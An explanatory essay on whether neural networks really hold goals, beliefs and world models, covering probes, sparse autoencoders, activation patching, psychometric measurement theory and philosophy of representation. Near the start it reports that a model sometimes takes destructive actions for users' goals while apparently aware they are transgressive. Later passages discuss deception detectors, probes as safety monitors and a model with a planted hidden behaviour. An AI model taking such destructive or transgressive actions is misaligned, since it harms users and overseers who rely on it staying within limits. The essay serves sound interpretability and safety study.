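# Do neural networks really contain the goals, beliefs and world models that interpretability research describes?

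## What is being claimed when researchers say a network has a belief, a goal or a world model?

Mechanistic interpretability research examines the internal computations of neural networks to explain what the networks do. Its explanations often use words from psychology. Researchers describe networks as having goals, believing statements or keeping maps of their surroundings ("world models"). Companies use such words too. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its model Mythos 5 sometimes takes destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware" that these actions are transgressive.

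When researchers say a network has a belief, a goal or a world model, they are claiming that it contains and uses a variable, meaning a quantity such as a destination or a degree of belief. Whether such variables exist is hard to determine, partly because a network contains only numbers and partly because the claim can mean several different things.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. After that the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.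 A layer with a thousand units produces a vector of a thousand activations, or a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The network takes in a picture of the maze and outputs a move. It has 15 convolutional layers (a design common in image processing) and 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through the network there are 128 "channels", each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. The cheese was always somewhere in the top right corner during training, but could be anywhere in the maze in later tests.

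Language models mostly have a different design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through all its layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the stream:

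$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{perceptron output}$$

A token's vector at any depth is its initial encoding plus everything earlier components have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this vector as a shared communication channel.

No single number in the residual stream has a privileged role, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations. A direction for "this text is in French" would be a vector along which the activations lie further out when the text is French. Researchers measure how far out by taking the dot product, which means multiplying the activation vector and the direction vector entry by entry and adding up the products. The idea that networks represent concepts this way is the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as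 a useful approximation with known counterexamples. The usual word for whatever a direction represents is "feature", but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for the thing inside the network (a unit, a direction) and for the property of the input that it stands for (a curve, a bridge).

### More features than dimensions

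A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. A language model presumably has to represent far more properties of text than that. It can get around the limit by using directions that overlap a little, which is called superposition.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. Three arrows of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and each stands for one feature. The dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is the first arrow, and its dot products with the three arrows are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. Two activations can therefore represent three features when only one is present at a time. Errors appear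 when features occur together. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel, the activations are (0, 0), and no method can tell this input from one with no features.

Overlap is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the networks represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so larger spaces have room for many more features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear readouts can also recover exponentially many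 features, provided few are active at a time.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Many of their units respond to several unrelated things, which is consistent with superposition, but Barez and colleagues note that this can happen even when there are enough units for each thing to have its own. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, there is little reason to expect a single unit to represent a goal.

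### Reading and changing the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations alone. Suppose a layer had just two activations, and the property was "the exit lies to the left". The researcher collects activations from mazes where the answer is known and fits a weight to each activation, plus a constant. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is −0.5, a maze that produces the activations (1.5, 0.5) scores 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. The logistic function converts that score to a probability of 0.88 that the exit lies to the left. Activations of (0.2, 1.0) score −1.1, for a probability of 0.25. The researcher then measures how often the probe is right on mazes not used in the fitting. The vector (2, −1) is the probe's direction, and the probe's output depends only on the position of the activations along it. Activations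 of (2.0, 1.5) therefore also score 2, although the network is in a different state than at (1.5, 0.5).

Probes can only find properties that somebody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. One half turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, the other half rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from *z*, and training minimises

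$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each activation vector is then represented as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A person, or often another language model, looks at the inputs on which an entry of *z* is large and gives the entry a name, which is a guess about what it stands for.

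An intervention, unlike either of these tools, changes the network's computation. It sets some activations to chosen values partway through and lets the remaining layers run. Researchers copy in activations from a different input (patching), delete a direction (ablation), or add a fixed vector (steering). In the example above, deleting the direction (2, −1) from the activations (1.5, 0.5) leaves (0.5, 1.0), and the probe's score drops to its constant, −0.5, as it would for any maze. If the network's moves then change, that is some evidence that it was using the information the probe detected. If they stay the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of that information elsewhere.

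### Four claims in one sentence

Now take the sentence "the maze network has the goal of reaching the cheese". Somebody who asserts it may be claiming any of the following:

1. One can predict the cheese's location, or the network's destination, from the activations.
2. The network uses what one predicts, so that changing it changes the moves.
3. One separable part carries it, meaning a component, direction or subspace that one can change without changing other variables.
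4. It deserves the word "goal".

Prediction is the easiest to establish, and it is easy to read too much into it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the maze one on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose residual stream has 2,880 numbers per token. The model received a grid as text and moved towards a goal square one step at a time. From activations at the end of the prompt, a two-layer probe told walls, open squares, agent and goal apart with about 70 percent accuracy. On the 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe reached only 39.1 percent, compared with 75.7 percent for the two-layer probe. The two-layer probe's best guess for the goal square was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids, so the activations do hold a rough map of the grid.

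To test whether the model uses this map to choose its moves, Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Patching a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had worked, did not change the moves. Patches had an effect only when they covered all layers at once, and only at the tokens of the grid or just before the answer. The model may still use the map, since the information it uses may be spread over many layers. But these results don't show that it does, and Barez and colleagues warn that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

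On use, the maze network offers better evidence. Mini and colleagues found, by looking at the activations, that 11 of the 128 channels follow the cheese around the maze. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a different maze, and checked the network's most probable move at the square where the route to the cheese parts from the route to the top right corner. When the cheese lay somewhere else in the second maze, the move changed in 40 percent of cases. When it lay in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. If the channels were mere leftovers, the cheese's position in the second maze should have made no difference. (The 40 percent is not a mark out of 100, either. A different cheese position will sometimes call for the same move.)

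The eleven channels carry only part of the network's information about the cheese's position, with some redundancy, and they seem to carry other information too. Setting a single activation out of the 32,768 to a large positive value often sent the network to the corresponding region of the maze, past the real cheese. But moving the cheese itself redirected the network more reliably than any edit to the channels, and Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese by mechanisms they had not found. The 11 percent figure suggests that something besides the cheese's position passes through the channels. The network could still be using the cheese's position all the time, even though the goal is not stored cleanly in these eleven channels.

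Even if further work resolved these problems and found every part of the network that carries the cheese's location, the word "goal" would still be open to dispute. The channels track the cheese, but the network often goes to the top right corner instead, where the cheese was during training. Three measures of distance predicted which it would do in 82.4 percent of about 5,000 mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The network also sometimes fails to go where an edited activation would direct it, just as it sometimes fails to go to real cheese. A record of something's location that may or may not lead to movement towards it looks more like a belief, or an entry on a map, than a goal. The goal, if there is one, seems to lie in whatever turns the record into movement. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, which is accurate if "goal" means "target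 square". Whether they represent goals in a stronger sense depends on what goals are, which more measurements of channel 55 won't show. Philosophers disagree about whether a goal has to be a separate part of a system at all.

Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a finer scale, with six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder that reads the activations does better than a guess made without them. At the highest, an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts the results of changes that nobody used to construct it. They caution that the levels do not form a chain in which each implies the next, and neither do the four claims here. For example, a network can use a variable that no separable part carries. All six levels concern features and their role in the computation, so none of them establishes when a psychological name for a feature is justified.

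### Why the words matter

AI safety research relies heavily on psychological words, which makes it hard to avoid the problem by dropping them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Williams and colleagues summarise the standard philosophical account of lying, which is asserting something one does not believe. Neither definition applies to anything if there are no beliefs or intentions.

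Describing a network's outputs cannot replace claims about its beliefs and goals. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and keeps quiet. A researcher who judged by outcomes would call it deceptive, although nothing in the machine selects the omission for its effect on anyone. Distinguishing it from a real deceiver requires claims about beliefs and aims. Smith and colleagues argue that this is the main obstacle to testing deception detectors, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Descriptions of misaligned goals also assume that a network has goals. For example, researchers describe the maze network as a case of goal misgeneralisation,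 the competent pursuit of an unintended goal.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes have gone from a diagnostic technique to active safety monitors. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), they now run in production to catch misuse, and they need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. Some of this work requires only prediction. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on a model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour in which, more than 99 percent of the time, simple linear probes ranked inputs that triggered the behaviour above inputs that did not. This did not require knowing whether the model intended anything. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 may require more than prediction, depending on what "aware" means. A probe could establish that the activations allow one to predict that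 an action is transgressive, but not that the model takes this into account when it acts.

A detector for deceptive intent also needs a consistent internal pattern to detect. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that consists only of an enormous table of stored replies. An observer might reasonably classify some of the replies as strategic deception. But the table's internals would presumably contain no pattern that set those replies apart, so a probe that had learned to flag some of them could not detect the rest.

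## How does a variable measured badly differ from one that does not exist?

A probe for deceptive intent that misses most deceptive replies may be a bad probe, or there may be nothing for it to detect, as with the table of stored replies. The score is low in both cases. Psychologists have faced the same problem since the start of the twentieth century, mostly with intelligence, which nobody can observe directly, and they have worked out much of the mathematics for dealing with it.

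### Readings with error in them

An indicator is anything observable that a researcher takes as a sign of a posited variable, such as an exam grade or a probe's output. The usual model of how the two are related is

$$\text{reading} = \text{loading} \times \text{true value} + \text{error}$$

The loading is how strongly the reading responds to the variable. Measurement error is the difference between the reading, adjusted for the instrument's scale, and the true value. The model assumes that this error averages zero and is unrelated to the true value. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt write in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (2020) that much of the evaluation of psychological tests rests on this model.

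Reliability is the share of the variation in the readings that comes from the true value. If the readings and true values are both scaled to have variance 1, reliability equals the square of the loading. An instrument with a loading of 0.8 therefore has a reliability of 0.64, and error accounts for the other 36 percent of the variation. Researchers can't observe the true values, so they often estimate reliability by correlating two readings from the same instrument. If the errors are independent, the two readings share only the true value, so their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which equals the reliability.

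Error also makes relationships look weaker than they are, an effect known as attenuation. Suppose X is a reading of one variable and Y a reading of another. Independent errors add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, so the correlation between the readings is the true correlation multiplied by both loadings:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_X \times \text{reliability}_Y}$$

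If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation is about 0.38, which is 0.6 multiplied by 0.632, the square root of the product of the reliabilities. The correction that the English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904 divides 0.38 by 0.632 to recover the 0.6. Testing more people would not recover it, because a larger sample only estimates the 0.38 more precisely. The statistician Karl Pearson nevertheless preferred huge samples to Spearman's correction, according to Tredoux's (2025) commentary on Spearman's disputes.

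*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists several sources of error in measuring language models, including the system prompt and the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The accuracy of probes can also fluctuate sharply between runs, datasets and random seeds, according to *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (2025). Repeating a measurement will expose errors of this kind, but not a mistake that every measurement shares, such as one caused by a misleading phrase in every prompt. Reliability will look high despite the shared mistake.

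### Error in what?

All of this arithmetic assumes that a true value exists, and Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that it has to. (A latent variable is one that researchers infer from indicators because they can't observe it.) Suppose an intelligence test ranks John above Jane. Researchers can use the theory behind the test to estimate the probability that this ranking is mistaken. But the ranking can only be mistaken if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. Likewise, anyone who says that a probe measures a network's beliefs with a certain error assumes that the network has beliefs.

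Borsboom and colleagues reject defining the variable as the score itself to avoid the assumption. They argue that every set of questions would then measure a different variable by definition, and it would make no sense to ask whether two tests measure the same thing. By the same reasoning, two probes for "the exit lies to the left", trained on different layers, would measure different variables, and neither could mismeasure its own.

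They also argue that the variable has to cause the readings. Dominant people tend to agree with "I would make a good military leader" because they are dominant. This is a common cause model, in which several indicators agree because one underlying variable produces them all. If the variable is held fixed, the indicators become unrelated, so among equally dominant people the answer to one question would not help predict the answer to the next. Socioeconomic status, by contrast, is calculated from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise changes a person's status and not the reverse. Such an index may predict health very well without existing apart from its components.

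An older account, given by Cronbach and Meehl (1955) in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, requires less. They wrote it after an American Psychological Association committee had spent four years on what to check before publishing a test. A test has construct validity if it measures the theoretical quantity, or construct, it is meant to measure. As Freiesleben (2026) explains their view in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. Researchers validate a test by checking the relations the network predicts, and they don't have to say what the construct is made of. For instance, people diagnosed with depression should score high on negative emotion in a personality test, and reasoning scores should correlate with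 working memory scores.

However, a different variable may explain the correlations in the network. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence in language models. The makers' evidence is that models which do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on IntelliBench. But scores on all the benchmarks might reflect how much computation went into training each model. If so, the older benchmarks never measured intelligence, and agreement with them is evidence against IntelliBench.

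A well-tested network of correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what a model will do. But a researcher who plans to remove a bad goal by editing activations needs more, because the goal has to exist in the model for the edit to remove it.

### Thomson's counterexample

A good fit between a common cause model and the data does not show that the common cause exists. Spearman noticed that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects all correlate, and he proposed that one variable, general intelligence or *g*, is their common cause. If it is, the correlation between any two subjects should equal the product of their loadings on *g*. Then, if any four subjects are split into two pairs, multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same result for every possible split. Shalizi (2016), in the textbook chapter *Factor Models*, reports that Spearman's data fitted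 this pattern well, and that Spearman concluded that general intelligence must exist.

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed during the 1910s that this doesn't follow. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, equally important causes that vary independently from person to person, each with variance 1. Each test's score is the sum of a random selection of them. Test A draws on 64 and test B on 36.

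Because the selections are random, A can be expected to include 64 percent of B's 36 causes, or about 23. These shared causes are the only reason for the scores to go together, so the covariance is 23.04. The variances are 64 and 36, which makes the standard deviations 8 and 6. The correlation is therefore 23.04 / (8 × 6) = 0.48. In general, if there are *N* causes and the tests use shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them,

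$$r_{12} = \frac{N p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{N p_1}\,\sqrt{N p_2}} = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}$$

This is the product of √*p*₁ and √*p*₂, which is what a single common cause with those loadings would produce. Here the loadings would be 0.8 and 0.6. Two more tests, C and D, with shares of 0.49 and 0.25, would have loadings of 0.7 and 0.5, and the expected correlations are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
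| B | 0.48 | | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.42 | | 0.35 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | |

Spearman's check comes out perfectly. A with B times C with D is 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168, and the other two pairings, 0.56 × 0.30 and 0.40 × 0.42, give 0.168 as well. One common factor fits these numbers exactly, although nothing in the set-up is a common cause of all four tests. (In any particular draw the overlaps will differ a little from their expected sizes. The discrepancy shrinks as the number of causes grows.)

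Thomson checked this by hand, using a deck of cards to select the causes and 5,220 dice for their values. Shalizi repeated the exercise on a computer with 500 shared causes, 11 tests and 50 simulated people. A single factor accounted for 42 percent of the variance, and the standard test of fit did not reject it (p = 0.242). Over 200 repetitions, the test behaved much as it would have if the one-factor model had been true. Shalizi's earlier essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) does the same with 2,766 independent abilities.

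High reliability doesn't show that a variable exists either. Thomson's tests, in the version above, contain no error, so anybody who takes test A twice gets the same sum of the same 64 causes, and its reliability is 1. Reliability shows that an instrument responds to something stable, which can be a fixed selection of 64 unrelated causes.

A good fit also doesn't show what kind of variable there is. Borsboom and colleagues cite a proof that a model with five continuous factors and a model with six distinct types of people can produce the same means, variances and covariances. Those statistics alone therefore can't show whether people vary along psychology's "Big Five" personality traits or fall into six personality types.

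Reification means treating a statistical summary as if it were a thing. In The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* (2026), Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht accuse interpretability research of it. They describe the sparse autoencoder as a modern form of factor analysis, and they object that researchers have a language model name the resulting features, sometimes absurdly. The label for one feature that responded to the word "In" described a space followed by a capital T or D. The comparison with factor analysis is fair for the dictionary of features by itself, since a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if the network doesn't use its entries as variables. But researchers can also change a feature's value and observe the effect, which Spearman could not do with *g*, the general intelligence factor he inferred from children's grades. In the essay's main example, Anthropic's researchers found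 a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, fixed the corresponding activations and asked the model what it was. It replied that it was the bridge.

Tredoux thinks that Thomson's argument proves less than it seems to. Any of the small causes can contribute to any test, so he sees the pool of causes as just general ability divided into parts. He has a point, because the total of all 100 causes is a definite quantity. It correlates with test A at 0.8 and with test B at 0.6, exactly as *g* would, and once one controls for it, the expected correlation between A and B falls to zero. No analysis of correlations between the tests could distinguish the total from a common cause. Unlike a common cause, though, the total can change only if some of the small causes change, and the effect on the tests depends on which ones.

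### Four ways to tell the cases apart

A better instrument can help distinguish the two cases. For example, averaging four independent readings with a reliability of 0.5 cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the reliability to 0.8. If a variable is real, estimates of it should settle down as measurement improves, and its observed correlations should rise towards their true values (from 0.38 towards 0.6 in the earlier example). Estimates that keep changing with the random seed or the wording of the prompt, however good the instruments get, suggest that there is no true value to measure. Convergence is weaker evidence than non-convergence, because averaging does not remove an error that all the readings share, and the average of a great many of Thomson's tests would also converge, on the total of the small causes.

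Comparing instruments that work in different ways is more informative. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a paper on turning text into social measurements, describes two properties to check before using a score. Convergent validity is agreement with an independent measure of the same construct, and discriminant validity is distinctness from nuisance variables. Spearman's correction, which adjusts a correlation for the unreliability of the instruments, matters a great deal for the first check. Suppose that a probe with a reliability of 0.8 and a set of prompted answers with a reliability of 0.5 are both supposed to measure how confident a model is. If they measure one variable with only independent error, the true correlation is 1 and the observed one should be about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.38 would correspond to a true correlation of only 0.6, so the instruments would be measuring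 two related but different things, and reducing the noise would not make them agree.

Thomson's tests A and B fail this check, because they have no error to correct and still correlate at only 0.48. But they could fail it even if *g* were real. Spearman believed that every test measures general intelligence plus an ability specific to that test, and a specific ability is just as stable as a general one. Passing isn't conclusive either. Two probes trained on the same faulty labels can agree because both learned the same errors.

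The most direct way to distinguish a common cause from Thomson's tangle is to intervene. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove that if a single variable lies behind the indicators, and everything else is connected to the indicators only through it, then any treatment must change them in proportion to their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, a treatment that raises A by 0.4 must raise B by 0.3. A treatment that changed A but not B would refute the model, however well it had fitted the correlations. The same rule applies to later outcomes. When they compared answers to a widely used life satisfaction questionnaire with later deaths, the answers of those who died and those who survived did not differ in proportion to the loadings. They took this as strong evidence against a single "life satisfaction" variable behind the answers, though it doesn't show what is there instead.

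Thomson's model shows both a good and a bad use of this test. If a treatment raises ten of the 100 causes by 1 each, and test A uses nine of the ten while test B uses one, then A rises by 9/8, or 1.1 standard deviations, and B by 1/6, or 0.17. A common cause would have raised them in the ratio of 0.8 to 0.6. But if another treatment raises all 100 causes by 0.1, A rises by 6.4/8 = 0.8 standard deviations and B by 3.6/6 = 0.6, exactly as a common cause would predict. A single successful intervention is therefore weak evidence for a common cause if it affects all the causes at once. Researchers need several interventions that reach the supposed variable by different routes, some of them narrow.

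Finally, a test may work only for the group it was calibrated on. Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance if people with the same true value get the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should check this before interpreting a language model's score on a human test. Their example is a personality questionnaire, which includes reversed items to catch people who agree with everything. A model that answers 4 out of 5 both to "I am talkative" and to "I am quiet" gets a 4 and, after reversal, a 2. Its average is 3, close to the human average, so it seems to have an ordinary personality even though it just tends to answer 4. If invariance fails, either the test is flawed for the new group or the construct is different in that group.

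A probe's score can also drop in a new context because the input contains less information about the variable. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task that required them to infer how much the true effect varied between studies. When the data changed, the score of a probe for the total weight of the evidence, measured as the share of variance predicted, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best possible score from the full input, which Garg could calculate, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. On a scale from the score obtainable from the simplest part of the input alone to this best possible score, the probe reached 78 percent before the change and 82 percent after it, so the networks had kept about as large a share of the available information as before.

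### Four verdicts

These tests make it possible to replace "real or not?" with a choice between four verdicts:

1. **Real but measured badly.** A separable part of the network carries the variable, and the instruments add a lot of error.
2. **Several variables under one name.** The network contains two or more variables that one can change separately, and researchers have given them a single label. Total cholesterol is a medical example, since it adds up particles with different effects on the heart.
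3. **A pattern with no separable part.** A regularity in what the network does supports prediction, but no such part carries it.
4. **Absent.** There is neither a part nor a pattern, and any apparent success comes from the instrument, the input or chance.

If a variable is real but measured badly, better instruments should give increasingly similar results, and well-aimed interventions should change its indicators together. If one name covers several variables, some interventions will change one group of indicators but not another. Thomson's total is a pattern with no separable part. The boundary between such a pattern and several variables under one name is vague, though, and someone interested in the individual causes might prefer to call the total a hundred variables.

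The hardest conclusion to establish is that a variable does not exist, because a better instrument might still find it. Absence becomes more plausible if the same analysis does equally well on a null model, a system known to lack the variable. Sühr and colleagues recall that early "saliency maps", pictures meant to show which parts of an image a network had relied on, looked convincing until researchers got similar maps from networks with random weights.

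The verdicts can be hard to tell apart in practice. A network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan that fails on detours might have a poor map or no map. A "latent belief" fitted to a language model's answers could fall under any of the four verdicts.

### Is the causal standard too high for networks?

Freiesleben argues that Borsboom's standard, on which a construct must exist and cause the readings, is too strict for research on language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, rather than behave in ways that resemble them. He recommends Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws instead, which should be easier to apply to models than to people because researchers can give one model as many tests as they like. He admits that when a predicted correlation fails to appear, researchers can't tell from the data whether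 the test or the theory is at fault, though for now he would usually blame the test.

The obvious reply is that researchers can look inside a network and change it in ways they can't with a mind. This matters because Borsboom and colleagues also pointed out that a model of intelligence describes how people differ from one another, and it doesn't follow that Einstein's intelligence caused any of his answers. Height is different, because platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Psychologists have no equivalent way to change someone's intelligence. Interpretability researchers can do something similar with a network by running it again on the same input with a few activations changed, as Mini and colleagues did with the channels that track the cheese.

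Freiesleben anticipates this reply and isn't persuaded. He says the mechanisms that researchers have isolated are mostly narrow, such as those for Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and he wants robust links between internal structures and the whole range of behaviour that makes up a capability like reasoning. That is a reasonable demand for reasoning, which is a label for performance on many tasks and may well turn out to be a pattern or several variables under one name. The objection is weaker against claims about a maze network's destination, where researchers are looking for one quantity and have a fairly clear idea of what should happen if they change it.

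## Must a belief or goal be a separate part of the network to be real?

Suppose researchers search a network thoroughly and find no component, direction or subspace that encodes a particular goal, yet they can predict the network's behaviour very well by assuming it has that goal. Philosophers disagree about whether such a network has the goal. They developed most of their positions between the 1970s and the 1990s, with people and animals in mind, and the positions differ on what counts as evidence.

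| Position | What it takes to have a belief or goal | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | An inner state that stands for something and helps to cause behaviour | What the activations carry, and what happens when someone changes them |
| Eliminativism | The same, but nothing in the system qualifies | Signs that its stored information does not divide into separate states |
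| Interpretationism | Conduct that beliefs and goals predict well | Behaviour in many different situations |
| Pragmatism | Nothing in particular, since existence is the wrong question | Whether the description helps with the task at hand |

### An inner state that stands for something

Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske are the best-known representationalists. They hold that believing there is a fire means having an internal state that represents a fire and plays the right part in causing one's behavior. The main difficulty is explaining what makes a state represent something. Tree rings, an example used in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), carry information about a tree's age, but the tree has no beliefs about its age.

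Dretske held that a state carries the information that there is a fire only if, given the state and some background conditions, the probability of a fire is 1. Belief must involve more than this, because a state carrying that information can't occur without a fire, and people often believe false things. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain how Dretske and Fodor each made room for error. For Dretske, what a state represents depends on the information it carried at the end of a learning period, so it can occur later without a fire and be wrong. Fodor argued that a painted mule can make someone think "zebra" only because zebras cause that thought too, so the thought is about zebras and is mistaken when a mule causes it.

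In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned these ideas into three conditions that researchers can test on a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, paraphrase them. A pattern of activations *h* represents a property *Z* if it meets all three:

- **Information.** The activations reduce uncertainty about *Z*, so that a probe can predict it. The measure is mutual information, $I(h;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, where *H* is uncertainty in bits. If an exit is equally likely to lie left or right, *H(Z)* is 1 bit. If the activations always allow 90 percent confidence, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so they carry 0.53 bits.
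- **Use.** The network does its task worse if someone removes this information from the activations.
- **Misrepresentation.** Copying in activations from an input that has *Z* makes the network more likely to treat an input without *Z* as if it had it.

The maze network from the first section meets these criteria fairly well. Its cheese channels carry information about where the cheese is and affect the network's moves. Editing a single activation could send the network to a region with no cheese, which looks like misrepresentation.

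Not everyone accepts the misrepresentation condition. It is appealing because errors inside a system can explain errors in its behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a circuit with a variable for whether two faces show the same expression. If the variable has the value for "same" when the faces differ, that helps explain why the circuit gives the wrong answer. But Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a person who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Since representations produce success or failure only together with a way of using them, Yetman drops the condition. He instead requires that the information enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the surroundings. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Nicholas Shea,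 is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by whatever route is open.

He may be right about the definition, but the misrepresentation test is worth keeping. Making a network commit one particular mistake is harder than making it perform worse, which almost any damage can do.

Meeting these conditions is not enough for having a belief, for which Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed further criteria. It falls even further short of having a goal, because Yetman's definition covers only states that are supposed to match the world, whereas a system with a goal tries to make the world match the goal.

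Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly criticises research that looks only for concepts. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from wanting one to start. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", a system that would record a model's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief, desire or supposition, towards a particular proposition. The log might record that a model assigns a 90 percent probability to a program failing its tests and has the goal that the program pass. Chalmers avoids having to settle whether models have minds by allowing "generalised" attitudes,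 which even a thermostat could have when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70.

A complete log would have to include beliefs that are not currently active. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers calls such beliefs dispositional and says that in a neural network they would be in the weights. Active beliefs, which he calls occurrent, would be in the activations, and Harding's conditions apply to the activations. The best-known argument that networks contain no beliefs is about the weights.

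### The argument that there are no beliefs

In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon published *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. "Connectionism" was then the usual name for research on neural networks, and folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. The argument goes like this:

1. Folk psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete. A person can gain or lose one belief and keep the rest, and can act on one belief while another, which would have led to the same action, plays no part.
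2. In some neural networks, stored information is not discrete in this way.
3. If human memory works like those networks, nothing in people's heads has a property that beliefs must have.
4. In that case, there are no beliefs.

They illustrate discreteness with a story about Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would let him conclude that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which belief he used.

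For the second premise, Ramsey and his co-authors built a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded 16 simple propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as strings of sixteen ones and zeros, and trained the network to give an output near 1 for true propositions and near 0 for false ones. It learned all 16. The network had 68 weights and five constants, and every answer passed through the same four hidden units, so no separate group of weights stored "dogs have fur". They then trained a second network on the same 16 propositions plus "fish have eggs". In everyday terms the two networks differed by one belief, but their weights differed throughout. Ramsey and his co-authors concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition caused a given answer.

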